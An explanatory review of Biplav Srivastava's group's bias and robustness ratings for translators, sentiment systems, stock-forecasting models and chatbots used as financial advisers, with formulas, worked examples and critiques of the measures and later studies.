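# Biplav Srivastava's ratings of language models and forecasting models

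## How the rating method works

Biplav Srivastava, a computer scientist at the University of South Carolina, leads a group that rates AI systems for bias and stability. The raters are outsiders with no access to a system's code or training data. They feed the system chosen inputs, measure how its outputs change, and publish a grade that a buyer can use without knowing the statistics behind it. Srivastava started with machine translators and then moved to sentiment analysis systems, which score how positive or negative a text is. In 2023 the group tested chatbots as financial advisers, cataloguing their errors without assigning grades. In 2024 it began rating models that forecast stock prices.

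Each rating starts as a raw score, such as the number of dollars by which a corrupted input changes a model's worst error. The raters sort the raw scores of all the systems under test and divide them into a few levels. A system's level is its rating, and a higher level normally means more bias or more error. A good rating therefore shows only that a system did better than others in the test, and it may still be unsafe to use.

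### From translators to causal ratings

Srivastava wrote the first of these papers, *Towards Composable Bias Rating of AI Services* (2018), at IBM Research with a colleague, Francesca Rossi. They had in mind a startup that builds an app on someone else's translation service and cannot inspect the training data. They generated short texts such as "She is a Florist. He is a Gardener.", translated each into another language and back into English, and counted the pronouns. In the first step, half the pronouns were "he" and half "she", and a service that returned a skewed mix was rated *biased*, the worst of three ratings. If a service passed, they tested it on texts with nine "he" to one "she", or the reverse. They rated it *data-sensitive biased* if it reproduced the skew and *unbiased compensating* if it evened the skew out.

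Srivastava and Rossi tested Google Translate and Yandex Translate by translating English text into each of eight middle languages and back, for 1,920 translations in all. Each service's worst language determined its overall rating. Both were rated biased, Google because of Turkish and Italian, and Yandex because of Hindi. Turkish and Hindi use one third-person pronoun for men and women, so the pronoun doesn't indicate whether to use "he" or "she" when translating back into English. Google received the best rating for Hindi, even though in one published example its round trip through Hindi turned a male nurse and a female optician into a female nurse and a male optician. A test based on counts could not detect the swap because the result still had one "he" and one "she".

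Counting also doesn't show what caused a skew. Kausik Lakkaraju, then Srivastava's doctoral student, addressed this problem with Srivastava and Marco Valtorta in causal ratings of sentiment systems, published in 2024. A rater can replace the name in "Amanda is feeling depressed" with a man's name and see whether the score changes. But if the test sentences pair women's names with gloomy words more often than men's, a plain comparison of gloomy with cheerful sentences mixes the influence of gender with that of the emotion word. Causal ratings are meant to separate the two influences.

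*Rating Multi-Modal Time-Series Forecasting Models* (Lakkaraju, Kaur and colleagues, 2024) extends the method to stock forecasting. *On Creating a Causally Grounded Usable Rating Method for Assessing the Robustness* (Lakkaraju, Kaur and colleagues, 2025) applies it to foundation models, which are large models pre-trained on broad data, and includes the rating algorithms.

### Windows, residuals and the causal diagram

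In the 2025 version a model reads 80 consecutive daily prices of one stock and predicts the next 20. The window then slides forward and the model forecasts again. The forecast minus the true price is the residual, and there are 20 of them per window. Lakkaraju and colleagues keep only the largest, because they want to show each model at its worst:

$$R_t^{\max} = \max_{1 \le i \le 20} \left(\hat{x}_{t+i} - x_{t+i}\right)$$

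This number is in dollars, so a gap between companies may reflect only their share prices. A model that overshoots every price by 5 percent has a residual of 20 dollars on a 400-dollar stock and 1.50 dollars on a 30-dollar stock. The formula also keeps the sign of each residual. Read literally, this means that if a model forecasts far too low on all 20 days, its residuals are all negative and the "largest" is its smallest miss. Taking absolute values first would fix that.

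Before the model makes a forecast, the experimenters may deliberately alter its input, a change called a perturbation. They set every 80th price to zero (P1), as in a typical data-entry error, halve it (P2), or delete it (P3), as in a failed transmission. P0 is the unaltered data. Under P1, P2 and P3, each 80-day window contains exactly one altered price. P2 is meant to resemble a stock split, among other things, although a real split also halves every later price.

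In the causal diagram, the perturbation P and the sensitive attribute Z may both affect the residual R. Z is a property that should not drive a model's errors; in the forecasting studies, it is the company or its industry. The diagram has an arrow from Z to P only if some companies' data is damaged more than others'. In that case Z is a confounder, a common cause of damage and error. If the damage falls mostly on expensive stocks, for example, damaged windows will show large residuals even if the damage has no effect on the model's errors.

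The notation do(P = 1) means that somebody sets the perturbation by hand. E[R | P = 1] is the average residual among the windows that happen to be damaged, whichever companies they come from. E[R | do(P = 1)] is the average residual if somebody damaged every window. When Z is the only confounder, an analyst can work this out from ordinary data by averaging within each company and then weighting the companies by their share of all windows:

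$$\mathbb{E}[R \mid do(P=p)] = \sum_z \mathbb{E}[R \mid P=p, Z=z]\,\Pr(Z=z)$$

Lakkaraju and colleagues ask four questions, each with its own measure:

1. Does the company or industry affect the residual when all companies' data suffer the same damage? (WRS)
2. Does the company or industry distort the apparent link between damage and residual when some companies' data suffer more damage? (PIE %)
3. How much does the damage itself change the residual? (APE)
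4. Does the damage make forecasts less accurate? (SMAPE, MASE and sign accuracy)

Only questions 2 and 3 call for causal adjustment.

### The measures

The weighted rejection score (WRS) uses Student's t-test, a standard check on whether two averages differ by more than chance would produce. The raters compare the largest residuals of each pair of industries, or of the companies within each industry, at three confidence levels. Each significant difference adds 1 to the score at 95 percent confidence, 0.8 at 70 percent, and 0.6 at 60 percent.

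$$\text{WRS} = \sum_{\text{pairs}} \sum_{i} w_i x_i, \qquad x_i = 1 \text{ if } |t| > t_{\text{crit},i}, \text{ otherwise } 0$$

The condition on the right is the standard rule that a difference counts when the absolute value of t exceeds the critical value. Lakkaraju and colleagues state it backwards in the 2024 paper and in a 2025 appendix, where they reject "no difference" when t is *smaller*. Their pseudocode adds nothing to the score when the critical value exceeds t, so the error seems to be only in the wording. Some scores published in 2025 don't fit the weights. Any sum of 1s, 0.8s and 0.6s is an even number of tenths, but the scores include 5.9 and 6.9. Weights of 1, 0.7 and 0.6 would produce both.

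Low confidence levels also let models score points by chance. At 60 percent confidence, the test finds a difference between two identical groups four times in ten. Over three pairs, an unbiased model would score about 1.6 points by chance, out of a possible 7.2. Overlapping windows make this worse because they share many of the same prices, while the t-test assumes independent observations.

The average perturbation effect (APE) is the change in the average largest residual that perturbation *i* causes:

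$$\text{APE} = \left|\,\mathbb{E}[R^{\max} \mid do(P=i)] - \mathbb{E}[R^{\max} \mid do(P=0)]\,\right|$$

To estimate it, Lakkaraju and colleagues use propensity score matching. They pair each perturbed case with an unperturbed one that was equally likely to be perturbed, then average the differences. When the only thing that influences the odds of damage is the company, this comes down to comparing windows of the same company. PIE % is the gap between the effect before matching (APE with subscript *o*) and after it (subscript *m*):

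$$\text{PIE \%} = \Big|\,|\text{APE}_o| - |\text{APE}_m|\,\Big| \times 100$$

An invented case with two companies shows how this behaves.

| | Average residual, undamaged | Average residual, damaged | Undamaged windows | Damaged windows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company A | $28 | $42 | 20 | 40 |
| Company B | $10 | $24 | 40 | 20 |

Within each company the damage adds 14 dollars, so APE after matching is 14. A naive comparison of all damaged with all undamaged windows gives 36 minus 16, or 20, because company A, with its big residuals, is over-represented among the damaged ones. PIE % is (20 − 14) × 100 = 600. As an ordinary percentage, the fall from 20 to 14 would be 30 percent. With prices in cents instead of dollars, the same model would get a PIE % of 60,000. The figure is a dollar amount multiplied by 100, and it makes sense only next to other figures from the same stocks. (The pseudocode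 leaves out the absolute values and would return −600 here.)

The accuracy measures are more familiar. Symmetric mean absolute percentage error (SMAPE) relates each miss to the size of the values and runs from 0 to 2, with lower values better:

$$\text{SMAPE} = \frac{1}{20}\sum_{i=1}^{20} \frac{|x_{t+i}-\hat{x}_{t+i}|}{(|x_{t+i}|+|\hat{x}_{t+i}|)/2}$$

Mean absolute scaled error (MASE) divides the average miss by the average one-day price change in the 80 input days. Numbering those days 1 to 80 and the forecast days 81 to 100:

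$$\text{MASE} = \frac{\frac{1}{20}\sum_{i=81}^{100}|x_i-\hat{x}_i|}{\frac{1}{80}\sum_{i=1}^{80}|x_i-x_{i-1}|}$$

Lower scores are better here too, but the measure is strict because it judges forecasts up to 20 days ahead against single-day price moves. If prices move randomly, repeating the last known price for all 20 days scores about 3.

Sign accuracy is the share of forecasts that get the direction right relative to the last observed price. Lakkaraju and colleagues describe it in words; in symbols, for N forecast days across all windows, with *t* the last input day of each window, it comes to

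$$\text{Sign accuracy} = \frac{100}{N}\sum \mathbf{1}\big[\operatorname{sign}(\hat{x}_{t+i}-x_t)=\operatorname{sign}(x_{t+i}-x_t)\big]$$

Higher is better, and coin-flipping gets about 50 percent.

### From raw scores to levels

Taking one perturbation and one measure at a time, the raters compute a raw score for every system. For APE and PIE %, they keep the worst value across several test samples. They sort the systems from lowest to highest score and call the sorted list the partial order. They then cut the list into L parts and give each system the number of its part, so with L = 3 the ratings are 1, 2 and 3. A lower rating is usually better, but for sign accuracy 3 is the best rating, because higher accuracy is better and the raters still sort from lowest to highest.

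A system's rating can change when another system joins the comparison, because the method divides systems into levels based on the number of distinct scores and ignores the gaps between them. Suppose systems A, B and C have APEs of 5, 14 and 30, and so get ratings of 1, 2 and 3. If system D joins with an APE of 60, the method divides the four scores into three levels, with A and B at level 1, C at level 2 and D at level 3. B and C have each improved by one level, though neither has changed.

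In a similar case from the published ratings, a baseline deliberately built to be biased has an industry WRS of 6.9 on untouched data and a rating of 3. When the experimenters halve prices, its score is still 6.9 but its rating is 2, because the nine systems produced only two distinct scores and so no system could be rated 3. A system rated alone gets 1 if its raw score is exactly zero and L otherwise, however small the score. Lakkaraju and colleagues always include the biased baseline and a second baseline that guesses at random. These give readers a point of comparison, but they also tend to rank among the worst systems, which makes the real models look better.

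### What matching adds

In the 2025 study, the experimenters introduce the confounding themselves. They apply the same perturbations to every company's data, then draw weighted samples in which perturbed windows from one chosen company or industry are twice as likely to appear as its unperturbed ones. They then use matching to remove this imbalance.

Matching comes from fields such as medicine, where nobody can observe the same patient both treated and untreated. A forecasting model has no such limit. An experimenter can run it on a window, damage the window, run it again and subtract:

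$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(R_i^{\text{damaged}} - R_i^{\text{undamaged}}\right)$$

In the invented case this gives 14 dollars at once, with no propensity scores. Matching can at best reproduce the answer.

PIE % also depends on how the sample was drawn. In the example, the 6-dollar gap is one third of 18 dollars, the difference between the two companies' ordinary residuals. That difference comes from the model and the share prices, but the one third is the excess of company A among the damaged windows, which comes from whoever drew the sample. Heavier weights would therefore raise the model's PIE % without any change in the model. Under equal weights, a ranking by PIE % can still carry information about the models, but much of that information is how far residuals differ between companies, which WRS already measures.

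The biased baseline provides a check on the method because its APE should be zero. Its residuals depend only on the company, so no perturbation can affect them. Lakkaraju and colleagues get zero when they match on company, but about 100 when they match on industry. Matching on industry can pair a perturbed Google window with an unperturbed Meta one, and the difference between the two companies is then counted as an effect of the perturbation. These differences should cancel out over many random pairs, so an APE near 100 suggests that the pairing was unbalanced or the samples were small. In either case, the industry APEs of the real models are less trustworthy than the company ones.

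Real data errors may well cluster. One data feed may drop values for pharmaceutical companies only, or a clerk who handles two bank stocks may be careless. An analyst who has only last year's damaged records and the forecasts made from them cannot run the forecasts on clean data, so matching is a sensible tool there. PIE % would then indicate how misleading a naive comparison is. I think this justifies having the tool, but not the twofold weights, which the experimenters chose without estimating them from any record of real errors.

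### ARC

*Rating AI Models for Robustness Through a Causal Lens* (Lakkaraju, 2025) generalised the ratings into a framework called ARC (AI Rating through Causality). ARC keeps the diagram's shape but replaces the residual with any outcome of a model. It covers sentiment analysis, time-series forecasting, binary classification and group recommendation (here, proposing teams of researchers for funding calls). In a public dataset of German credit applicants, for example, the input under study is loan size, the sensitive attributes are age and gender, and the outcome is the predicted credit risk.

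*ARC* (Lakkaraju, Valluru and colleagues, 2026) describes the web tool. Users can upload their own data, assign roles to its columns, and see ratings alongside a plot of accuracy against robustness. They must use a causal diagram fixed in advance, and the tool does not check whether the diagram is correct. Lakkaraju and colleagues defend the fixed diagram as a way to study well-defined questions and suggest refining it with expert knowledge or experiments.

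A wrong diagram usually leaves out a confounder. Lakkaraju plans to address this with a sensitivity analysis devised by the statistician Paul Rosenbaum. It uses matched pairs to calculate how much an unrecorded factor would have to change the odds of damage within a pair before the finding no longer held. If a small change is enough, the finding is fragile. The analysis would help most with uploaded records, where nobody controlled the damage. In the forecasting experiments, running each window twice would remove the doubt.

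Rating a system built from several models remains an unsolved problem. Srivastava and Rossi had an earlier table for rating two services used in sequence. If the second service compensates for bias, so does the pair. If both are biased, their errors may add up or cancel, so the pair needs new tests. There is no such table for the later numerical scores. Lakkaraju reports that the group has tested translators combined with sentiment systems but has found no formula, or even a bound, that relates the parts' raw scores to the combined system's score.

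In the newest attempt, the 2026 conference paper *Rating Composite AI Models for Robustness Through Probabilistic Planning*, Lakkaraju, Patra and colleagues avoid the problem by training a program to choose one component per stage. The program tries combinations on random batches of data and earns a reward for low bias and low cost. On 3,543 utterances from a tutoring chatbot, it chose to skip translation and use TextBlob, a word-list sentiment model, 93 percent of the time. Translation had a cost of 0.5 and a sentiment model 0.1, which must have favoured skipping translation. The program may pick good combinations, but it has to run the components on data to do so. Lakkaraju's 2026 doctoral defence slides, *Rating AI Models for Robustness through a Causal Lens*, state the goal as estimating robustness without full end-to-end tests. Lakkaraju and colleagues cite evidence that a chain of individually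 robust models can be less reliable than its parts, so even a simple bound such as "no worse than the worst component" may not hold.

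## Testing chatbots as financial advisers

Srivastava's group began its work on finance by asking whether a chatbot could advise somebody with a first credit card. Lakkaraju, Vuruma and colleagues put 13 questions to ChatGPT and Google's Bard (since renamed Gemini) for *Can LLMs be Good Financial Advisors?*, which they presented at a July 2023 workshop on planning for financial services. They sorted the errors into categories but assigned no causal ratings. Both chatbots have changed so much since then that the results are mainly of historical interest.

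The imagined user is a first-year college student with a bank account, a credit card and a little money to save, perhaps in a certificate of deposit, which pays a fixed rate of interest on money locked up for a set time. Seven of the questions concern only the credit card. One of those is in African American Vernacular English and two are in Telugu, an Indian language with nearly 100 million speakers. Two more questions involve the card and a bank balance, two involve the card and a certificate of deposit, and the last two involve all three products.

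### Two questions worked through

In Q1, a customer who owes 2,000 dollars on a card with a 2,800-dollar credit line is deciding whether to make a 1,000-dollar purchase now or later. The purchase would bring the debt to 3,000 dollars, 200 over the line, so they should wait or pay off part of the balance first. In Q2 the line is 3,800 dollars and the purchase fits, but the debt would then use 79 percent of the line, which can hurt a credit score. In Q3 the line is 2,800 dollars again, and the card gives 5 percent cashback on furniture. The cashback would be worth 50 dollars, which is not enough to cover the 200-dollar excess.

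Q12 is harder. The customer owes 2,800 dollars on the card and has exactly 2,800 in a checking account. The card charges 25 percent a year if they make the minimum payment of 100 dollars and 27 percent if they miss it. A certificate of deposit pays 6 percent. They can pay off the card, put the money in the deposit, or pay something on the card and deposit the rest. Over a year, with simple interest and no further payments, the choices compare as follows:

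| Choice | Card interest paid | Deposit interest earned | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay off the card | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Pay $100, deposit $2,700 | $675 | $162 | −$513 |
| Pay nothing, deposit $2,800 | $756 | $168 | −$588 |

Paying off the card is the cheapest option, though it empties the checking account. Keeping 300 dollars for emergencies would cost the customer about 75 dollars a year. Lakkaraju and colleagues set two conditions for a sound answer to Q12, and neither is met. The first is that the deposit must earn at least as much as the remaining debt costs, which rules out depositing the 2,700 dollars. The second is that the account balance must exceed the debt. The two are equal here, so a strict reading would also rule out paying in full. In Q13 the customer has 3,800 dollars, so they can pay off the card and still have 1,000 left to deposit.

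### The errors

Almost every answer lacked a table or graph. Apart from that, the commonest failure was impersonal advice, meaning a general recommendation that ignored some of the information in the question. Perceptual errors are cases where a chatbot misread the question or made assumptions about facts it didn't have. Out of 13 answers each, the counts were:

| Error | Bard | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
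| Impersonal advice | 7 or 8 | 6 |
| Mathematical errors | 2 | 1 |
| Perceptual errors | 2 | 1 |
| Grammatical errors | 0 | 2 |
| No table or graph | 12 | 13 |

The published figure for Bard's impersonal advice is 53.84 percent, or seven of 13 answers, but the list beside it has eight. Either way, the gap between the two chatbots is too small to mean much with so few questions.

Bard's zero for grammatical errors is misleading because it couldn't handle Telugu at all, and the table has no category for that failure. Both of ChatGPT's grammatical errors came in Telugu, where its replies were incomplete and hard to follow. If Bard's two failures in Telugu are counted, it went wrong in some way on all 13 questions and ChatGPT on eight, leaving aside the missing graphics. Only Bard's reply to Q11 included a visual aid, a table based on a misreading of the question.

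Bard gave a reasonable answer to a question in AAVE on the first try, while ChatGPT did so only when the question was repeated. This is weak evidence about how well either would serve real speakers, because the question contains phrases such as "usin' i's credit card", which look more like a mechanical respelling than anything a speaker would write.

A larger gap is that the categories do not record whether the recommendation was right. Both chatbots gave impersonal advice on Q12, but such advice can be correct, as "Always clear expensive debt before saving" would be. A detailed personal case for the deposit would not be classed as impersonal, yet it would cost the customer 513 dollars. Lakkaraju and colleagues do report one tendency relevant to correctness, which is that Bard leaned towards buying at once and, in one answer about furniture, listed only the advantages. ChatGPT encouraged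 an immediate purchase only when there was no risk.

In their example of the arithmetic, one month's interest on $2,250 at 25 percent a year comes to $46.23. Bard got this right when asked directly, and ChatGPT answered $46.90.

Lakkaraju and colleagues list five challenges for anyone testing such systems:

1. Answers to the same question change over time, so testers need to catalogue questions and answers carefully.
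2. Chatbots reason poorly with numbers. A link to a calculation engine such as Wolfram might help, though they worry that this part of the system could not learn.
3. Results need clearer graphics.
4. Customers need support in their own languages and dialects.
5. Testers need users from varied backgrounds, and this study considered only college students.

They call the work an initial study and say that its 13 questions, chosen to cover several kinds of credit-card decision, leave much untested. They suggest adding more questions of each kind and new topics such as student loans and stock purchases.

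### Names and a rule-based alternative

In November 2023 the group presented a follow-up, *LLMs for Financial Advisement* (Lakkaraju, Jones and colleagues, 2023), at ICAIF, a conference on AI in finance. It added a fairness test and a third chatbot, the group's own SafeFinance. The efficacy part uses the same 13 questions and reports the same findings for ChatGPT and Bard, including the figure of 46.90 dollars, so it doesn't appear to be a second measurement. It does include a model answer to Q1, which advises against the purchase because the customer would be using too much of the credit line but, oddly, doesn't mention that the purchase would exceed the limit.

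The fairness test concerns product discovery, when a customer is still finding out what to use. Lakkaraju and colleagues took four credit-card questions from published sources, including one about the best card for a beginner. They put a line such as "My name is Tanisha" before each question, using eight names that an earlier dataset associates with a race and a gender. With four nameless versions for comparison, that made 36 questions per chatbot. They ran the test once with a link to the page containing the answer and once without.

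To compare two answers they used the Jaccard distance. If A and B are the sets of distinct words in the answers, it is the share of all the words that appear in only one of them:

$$d(A,B) = \frac{|A \cup B| - |A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

The score runs from 0 for answers with identical vocabularies to 1 for answers with no word in common. It is a poor guide to whether two answers give the same advice. "Pay the card now" and "Do not pay the card now" score only 0.33 because they share four of six words. "Pay the card now" and "Clear your whole balance today" score 1, although they recommend the same thing.

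With the link, ChatGPT's and Bard's answers were far from the text on the page. ChatGPT replied that it couldn't open links and then answered anyway. Lakkaraju and colleagues saw no significant bias between names here. Without the link, the answers differed more from name to name, and ChatGPT's answers to one question varied widely. Lakkaraju and colleagues concluded that the answers depend on the user's details, but the design can't establish that. The count of 36 allows only one answer per name and question, and a chatbot can word its answer differently each time even for the same person. To separate the effect of a name from chance, they would have had to ask Tanisha's question several times and compare the variation among her answers with the difference between hers and Harry's.

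SafeFinance had a distance of 0 throughout because it returns stored answers word for word instead of composing new ones. Its builders start with a file of frequently asked questions and their official answers. One program labels each question with an intent, meaning what the customer wants to know, and another rewords the questions to produce more training examples. When a customer types something, Rasa, an open-source chatbot framework, matches it to the nearest intent, and SafeFinance returns the answer stored for that intent. A separate rule deflects questions that the builders don't want it to answer. Every reply is a passage that somebody wrote, so a bank can look up where it came from.

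Stored answers suit some questions very well. One of the four test questions comes from a customer who has received a suspicious call offering a lower card rate, and everyone in that position should get the same checked answer, whatever their name. But SafeFinance earned its perfect score on four questions whose answers it had already stored. Lakkaraju and colleagues put the 13 harder questions only to ChatGPT and Bard. Stored answers would be little use for most of these because they are unlikely to cover circumstances as specific as those of a customer with 2,800 dollars of debt, 2,800 dollars in the bank and the offer of a 6 percent deposit.

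Traceability also has limits on the questions that SafeFinance does cover. If the program picks the wrong intent, the customer gets an accurate quotation that answers a different question. The source may also have a stake in the answer, as a card company does when it explains which card to choose. SafeFinance is still the safer design for a bank's help page, though a customer whose question it deflects may ask ChatGPT instead. For decisions like Q12, its builders would need to add a small calculator for each kind of choice, which would make the advice traceable to a formula.

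### The 2023 failures in later studies

In *Can AI Help with Your Personal Finances?*, Hean, Saha and Saha (2024) gave ten models 554 financial-literacy questions. Scores averaged 68 percent, ranging from 53 percent for the small Llama 3 8B to 80 percent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and newer versions generally did better than older ones. On credit card questions, scores ranged from 40 to 80 percent. These models are now old, and questions with a single right answer are easier to mark than advice.

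The most thorough study of advice is *AI Financial Advice* (2026), by Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues, economists at MIT and Stanford. They asked 1,000 American adults to write to a chatbot about their finances and used the prompts of 952 of them. They then simulated 1,000 people from age 22 to at most 89. Each year, a simulated person takes a prompt from a respondent of similar age, income and employment, with the figures changed to fit the simulated person. GPT-5.2 answers, a second model turns the answer into dollar amounts, and the simulated person follows it exactly while jobs, wages and markets change at random. Gemini 3 Flash and the newer GPT-5.6 Terra gave similar results.

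On the whole, the advice was better than what people do now. A third of the respondents owned no shares, and in every age group more than a fifth had less than 10,000 dollars in savings. Nearly all the simulated people had more than that by age 30, and nearly all invested in shares, mostly through diversified funds. Real people would follow the advice less closely than the simulated people did, and the study didn't measure what they would do.

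Impersonal advice persists in a milder form. Thirty-one percent of the saving rates GPT-5.2 recommended were multiples of 10. More than 98 percent of the retirement withdrawals it recommended were at most 4 percent of savings, in line with a popular rule of thumb. When simulated people lost their jobs and about half their income, it recommended cutting spending by about half too, even if they had savings to draw on.

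Missing information explains only a little of this. The model could tailor its advice, but ordinary questions rarely led it to do so. When Choukhmane and colleagues added each person's full financial details to the prompt, 92 percent of withdrawals still stayed within the 4 percent rule. In the March 2026 version of their paper, they report that only 9 percent did when a structured prompt also stated assumptions about returns and taxes and told the model to act as a professional trained in life-cycle planning.

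**Changing answers** also remain a problem. Hean and colleagues repeated their quiz ten times and found the answers consistent, but open-ended advice is less stable. When Choukhmane and colleagues ran the same prompt through the whole process five times, the standard deviation for the median person was 6.5 percentage points for the recommended share of savings in stocks and $3,220 for yearly spending. Most of this variation came from differences in the advice itself, and little came from converting it into numbers.

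Evidence on **differences between groups** is now much better than the name test could supply. Choukhmane and colleagues took prompts that didn't reveal the writer's gender and added "I am a man" or "I am a woman" at random. The female label lowered the recommended share in diversified stock funds by 0.54 percentage points in a single year. Women's own wording lowered it by a further 0.96 points. Labels for race made almost no difference to it.

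Cude, Nicolini and Chatterjee (2026), at the University of Georgia and the University of Rome Tor Vergata, found larger gaps in a smaller study. They gave seven chatbots three household scenarios, then changed only the race or gender of the person described. According to Quartz, they used the free versions during one week in August 2025. The recommended emergency fund for the same family ranged from $19,500 to $37,500 depending on the chatbot. The University of Georgia reports in *Should a chatbot manage your bank account?* that ChatGPT, Copilot and DeepSeek recommended larger funds for women and African Americans than for white men. Claude recommended $37,500 for everyone.

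The widest gap was in DeepSeek's advice to investors with a low tolerance for risk. It recommended putting 75 percent in bonds for an African American man and 30 percent for a white man or woman. If DeepSeek's answers vary about as much as GPT-5.2's, two answers to the same prompt would typically differ by around 9 points, so chance is unlikely to explain a 45-point gap. Chance could easily explain smaller gaps. Putting 75 percent in bonds may be the better advice for a cautious investor, but whether a customer gets that advice shouldn't depend on race.

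The two studies don't necessarily conflict on race. The MIT and Stanford estimate is precise for stock funds but very imprecise for saving, where its standard error is nearly 3 percentage points, so it can't rule out the larger emergency funds reported in the other study. Accounts of the seven-chatbot study conflict on retirement withdrawals. The university states that all seven chatbots recommended withdrawing 4 percent for everyone, while Quartz reports that two suggested 5 percent for some profiles.

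**The choice in Q12** has been tested only indirectly. The simulated people in the MIT and Stanford study can't borrow, so they never choose between a card debt and a deposit. In a worked example from the March version, GPT-5.2 tells a 22-year-old to pay off high-interest debt, "esp. credit cards", before investing. That principle is right for Q12, but the user hadn't mentioned any debt, so the advice was generic. In Kiplinger's *We Gave AI Chatbots 5 Financial Challenges. Here's How They Did*, chatbots gave similar advice for a person who did have card debt. ChatGPT made the card balance the top priority, and Claude suggested paying off the most expensive debt first while saving three months of expenses.

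Arithmetic errors like the 46.90 dollars are almost certainly less common now, since current chatbots can run code for such sums, but none of these studies repeated the calculation or tested AAVE or Telugu. A fair retest would have speakers write their own questions, as Choukhmane and colleagues had their respondents do, and would count a failure to answer as an error.

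## Rating a forecasting model that reads numbers and images

A stock forecast is easier to grade than financial advice because the actual price is soon known. In June 2024, Srivastava's group and researchers at the bank JPMorgan published their first ratings of forecasting models. They mainly rated ViT-num-spec, which turns a price history into a picture and uses it to make a forecast. Lakkaraju and colleagues call this multimodal forecasting and conclude that it "can also be more robust" than forecasting from numbers alone. Their results support that only weakly, because they compared the model with just one old statistical method.

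### From prices to a picture

Zeng, Kaur and colleagues (2023), in *From Pixels to Predictions*, introduced ViT-num-spec at JPMorgan. It starts with 80 daily prices, scaled so that they lie between 0 and 1. A program then looks for waves in them, using a short burst of oscillation called a Morlet wavelet. In its standard form this is

$$\psi_s(x) = \frac{\pi^{-1/4}}{\sqrt{s}}\; e^{-x^2/(2s^2)}\; e^{j\omega x/s}$$

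The last factor is the wave (*j* is the square root of −1 and *ω* a fixed number), and the middle factor makes it fade out on both sides. A larger scale *s* gives a longer, slower burst. For each day *b* and each scale, the program lays the burst over the prices around that day and measures how well they match:

$$H(s,b) = \Big|\sum_{t=1}^{80} x_t\,\psi_s(t-b)\Big|$$

Plotting these values as brightness produces a heat map called a spectrogram. Time runs from left to right, with fast fluctuations at the top and slow ones at the bottom. The formula keeps only the size of each match, so a rise looks the same as its mirror-image fall. Zeng and colleagues therefore add a stripe along the top whose brightness, from 0 to 255, shows the price at each point in time.

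The finished image is 128 pixels square, and the stripe takes up the top 16 rows. A vision transformer, a neural network designed for images, cuts it into 64 squares, each spanning ten days of trading. Eight squares cover the stripe and the other 56 cover the spectrogram. The network learns how the squares relate to one another, and a small final network produces 20 forecasts, which the program converts back into dollars.

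The picture adds no information to the 80 prices. It can only make some patterns easier to find, and stock prices have few regular patterns. Zeng and colleagues tested whether the spectrogram helps by training the same network on the stripe alone, without the spectrogram. On artificial waves, adding the spectrogram cut MASE from 0.921 to 0.757. On 15,625 stock series, it cut MASE only from 3.464 to 3.461, a negligible improvement. Repeating the last known price scored 3.486. The full model got the direction right 54.4 percent of the time, while always predicting a rise would have been right 55.7 percent.

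### The 2024 test

Lakkaraju and colleagues tested two versions of ViT-num-spec. The first, called the "2014 version" here, was trained on prices from 2000 to 2014, the same years that Zeng and colleagues used. The second, called the "pandemic version", was trained on prices from March 2020 to November 2022, a period that began with the pandemic crash.

The test stocks were Meta and Google for social technology, Pfizer and Merck for pharmaceuticals, and Wells Fargo and Citigroup for financial services. In their 2025 follow-up on the same stocks, Lakkaraju and colleagues say the prices cover 28 March 2023 to 22 April 2024. Neither version of the model was trained on any of those prices.

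One of the three baselines, ARIMA, is a classical statistical method that extrapolates from recent prices, price changes and forecast errors. The biased baseline forecasts Meta perfectly, overshoots Google by 200 dollars and overshoots the other four companies by more. The random baseline picks a price from a range set for each company. That range must be very wide, because the random baseline's SMAPE in the 2025 study is 0.83, whereas picking at random between zero and twice the true price would score about 0.58. ARIMA is the only serious baseline, because the other two are easy to beat.

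Two of the five perturbations alter prices: drop-to-zero and value halved. The other three alter the picture. The experimenters change single pixels, change the colour saturation, or replace the price stripe with the output of a sentiment model. ARIMA uses no picture, so only the two price perturbations allow a comparison with it. The MASE figures, where lower is better, were:

| | Undamaged | Drop-to-zero | Value halved | Sentiment in place of prices |
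|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 version | 3.68 | 5.30 | 4.24 | 8.26 |
| Pandemic version | 3.89 | 11.18 | 6.16 | 3.93 |
| ARIMA | 3.79 | 18.36 | 8.24 | not applicable |

On undamaged prices, ARIMA and both versions of ViT-num-spec perform about equally. On damaged prices, both versions beat ARIMA. Lakkaraju and colleagues report that ViT-num-spec's MASE is 60 percent below ARIMA's, but this figure applies only to the 2014 version. It is the average of a 71 percent gap under drop-to-zero and a 49 percent gap under value halved. The same calculation for the pandemic version gives 32 percent.

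The 2014 version's result is good considering what a zero does to its input. Suppose a stock has traded between 280 and 320 dollars. One step of brightness in the stripe normally represents about 16 cents. If the program scales the prices after the damage, one zero stretches the scale to 0 to 320 dollars, so each step represents 1.25 dollars and the real movements almost vanish. Halving one price to 150 dollars stretches the scale less, to about 67 cents a step, which may be why both versions perform better with it.

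The sentiment result reverses the order of the two versions. Without the price stripe, the 2014 version's error more than doubles, while the pandemic version's hardly changes. The 2014 version may rely mostly on the stripe and the pandemic version mostly on the spectrogram. That would also fit the drop-to-zero result, because a sudden zero darkens one point of the stripe but leaves a bright flare across every row of the spectrogram. If so, the more robust version gets less from the image. This is only a guess, since it is based on just two trained networks.

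ARIMA had the best **sign accuracy** of the serious forecasters. In the 2025 study, where its MASE figures are identical, it predicted the direction correctly 60.08 percent of the time on undamaged data. This may show little skill. The biased baseline scored 62.60 percent by forecasting Meta perfectly and predicting a rise for the other five stocks. If each stock supplied the same number of forecasts, those five were above their last known price about 55 percent of the time. Meta's shares more than doubled over the period, so always predicting a rise would have done well on them too.

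### Why ARIMA did so badly

ARIMA's mean MASE under drop-to-zero is 18.36, with a standard deviation of 168.82. A spread that large usually means that a few windows had extremely large errors. If most windows scored 3.79, as on undamaged data, and the rest all failed equally badly, about seven windows in 1,000 would need a MASE of nearly 2,000 to produce both published figures. The whole test has only about 1,000 windows if the window moves forward one day at a time.

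SMAPE is a useful check because no window can score more than 2. In the 2025 study, ARIMA's SMAPE roughly doubles, from 0.040 to 0.084, while its MASE goes up almost fivefold. Seven windows in 1,000 with the worst possible score would add only about 0.015 to SMAPE, so ARIMA also became moderately worse in many ordinary windows. ARIMA is less robust to zeros, but by much less than the MASE figures suggest, which medians would have made clear.

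The test also alters only about 20 prices in total, three or four per company, because it sets every 80th price to zero and a stock trades on about 250 days a year. Each altered price appears in up to 80 overlapping windows. A different starting day would put the zeros on other dates, and a few of ARIMA's very large errors might disappear or new ones might appear. Repeating the test with several starting days would show how much the result depends on the starting day.

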